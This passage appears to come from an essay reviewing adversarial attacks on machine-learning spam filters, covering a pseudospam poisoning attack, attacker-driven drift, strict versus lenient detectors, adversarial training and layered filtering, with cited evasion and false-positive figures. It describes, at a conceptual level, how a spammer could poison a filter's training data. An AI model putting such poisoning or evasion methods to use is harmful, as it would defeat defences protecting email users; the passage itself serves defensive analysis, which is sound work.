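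The experiment didn't include an attack that gets spam delivered. Such an attack might resemble Nelson's pseudospam attack. The spammer would send harmless mail until the model learns to treat its headers as legitimate, then use the same headers for advertising. The comparison of scores on legitimate mail might miss this attack, which would be meant to change the scores of spam. The owner could run the same test on recent spam, but the sample wouldn't include headers that the spammer hasn't yet used for advertising. The damage would also be limited, because DeepQuarantine only delays mail and the other parts of the system would still examine the advertisement.

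### Evasion as a cause of drift

Attacks on a filter already in use also affect the next one, even when the attacker doesn't intend to poison its training data. Drift is a change in the data that makes a trained model less accurate over time, and engineers usually treat it as independent of the model. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that drift caused by an attacker depends on the model in use. The attacker probes that model and then sends more of whatever it accepts, so the filter's design partly determines what later attacks look like.

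The owner has a reason not to make the filter as strict as possible. Suppose all ham contains both "meeting" and "Thursday", and no spam contains either. A lenient filter accepts any message with at least one of the words, while a strict filter requires both. A spammer who includes or omits each word at random evades the lenient filter three times out of four and the strict one one time out of four. But a spammer who gets past the strict filter has learned to use both words, and then neither word distinguishes spam from ham. Against the lenient filter, the spammer may have added only "meeting", and the owner can recover by relying on "Thursday".

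Sethi and colleagues compared a strict detector, which accepts only what closely resembles legitimate training data, with a more lenient one that learns from both classes. On artificial data with ten features, 4% of attacks evaded the strict detector and 99% evaded the lenient one. On mouse-movement data used to tell people from bots, 88% and 99% did. Attacks on the strict detector ended up much closer to legitimate behaviour. On the mouse data, the researchers' measure of this closeness was 0.23 for the strict detector and 0.01 for the lenient one. The strict detector was also less accurate on the training data, at 96.4% compared with 100%.

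Biggio and colleagues had recommended the opposite, which was to draw the boundary tightly around legitimate examples so that attackers have to imitate them closely. They pointed out that imitation has limits, since a malicious file must still contain something that does harm. Spam has a similar limit because it must contain an offer and a way to respond. For email, I expect a strict text filter would push spammers towards ordinary-looking language, which language models now produce easily, but filters could still use the link and the sender as evidence. The experiments by Sethi and colleagues used no email, so they don't settle how strict a spam filter should be.

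### What stronger defences cost

Adversarial training puts altered messages into the training set with their correct labels. Lowd and Meek's retraining on padded spam was an early form, which worked well while the spammer kept to the same list of words. Biggio and colleagues and Hotoğlu and colleagues both suggest adversarial training for the attacks they studied, but neither group measured how well it works. Biggio and colleagues expected that better security would probably mean more false positives. A filter that learns many disguised versions of spam has to block a wider range of messages, which will include some ham.

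The owner can estimate this loss before putting a filter into use. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) recommends simulating attacks during design, with explicit assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Rosenberg and colleagues report one such test, which compared logistic regression with a linear support vector machine as spam filters. The two were equally accurate on unaltered mail, so only the simulated attack showed that logistic regression held up better when the attacker added the most effective good words.

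Layered filtering forces an attacker to defeat several kinds of evidence at once, but the layers' mistakes can add up. If a text model and a sender check each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate mail, a system that blocks whatever either one rejects could block up to 1% of it. Requiring both to agree would reduce these losses but let through any spam that fools one of them. Adding their scores, as SpamAssassin does with its rules, is a compromise, although strong enough evidence from one layer that a message is legitimate can outweigh evidence from another that it is spam.

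Quarantine is a less harmful way to use an unreliable layer, because a false positive delays a message instead of losing it. This might suit the language models that Hasan and colleagues tested. Claude's false positive rate of 2.4% on English mail is too high for blocking but may be tolerable for a second check. On translated mail, however, it would delay 24.1% of legitimate messages, so the filter's owner would need to measure the rate separately for each language its users write in.
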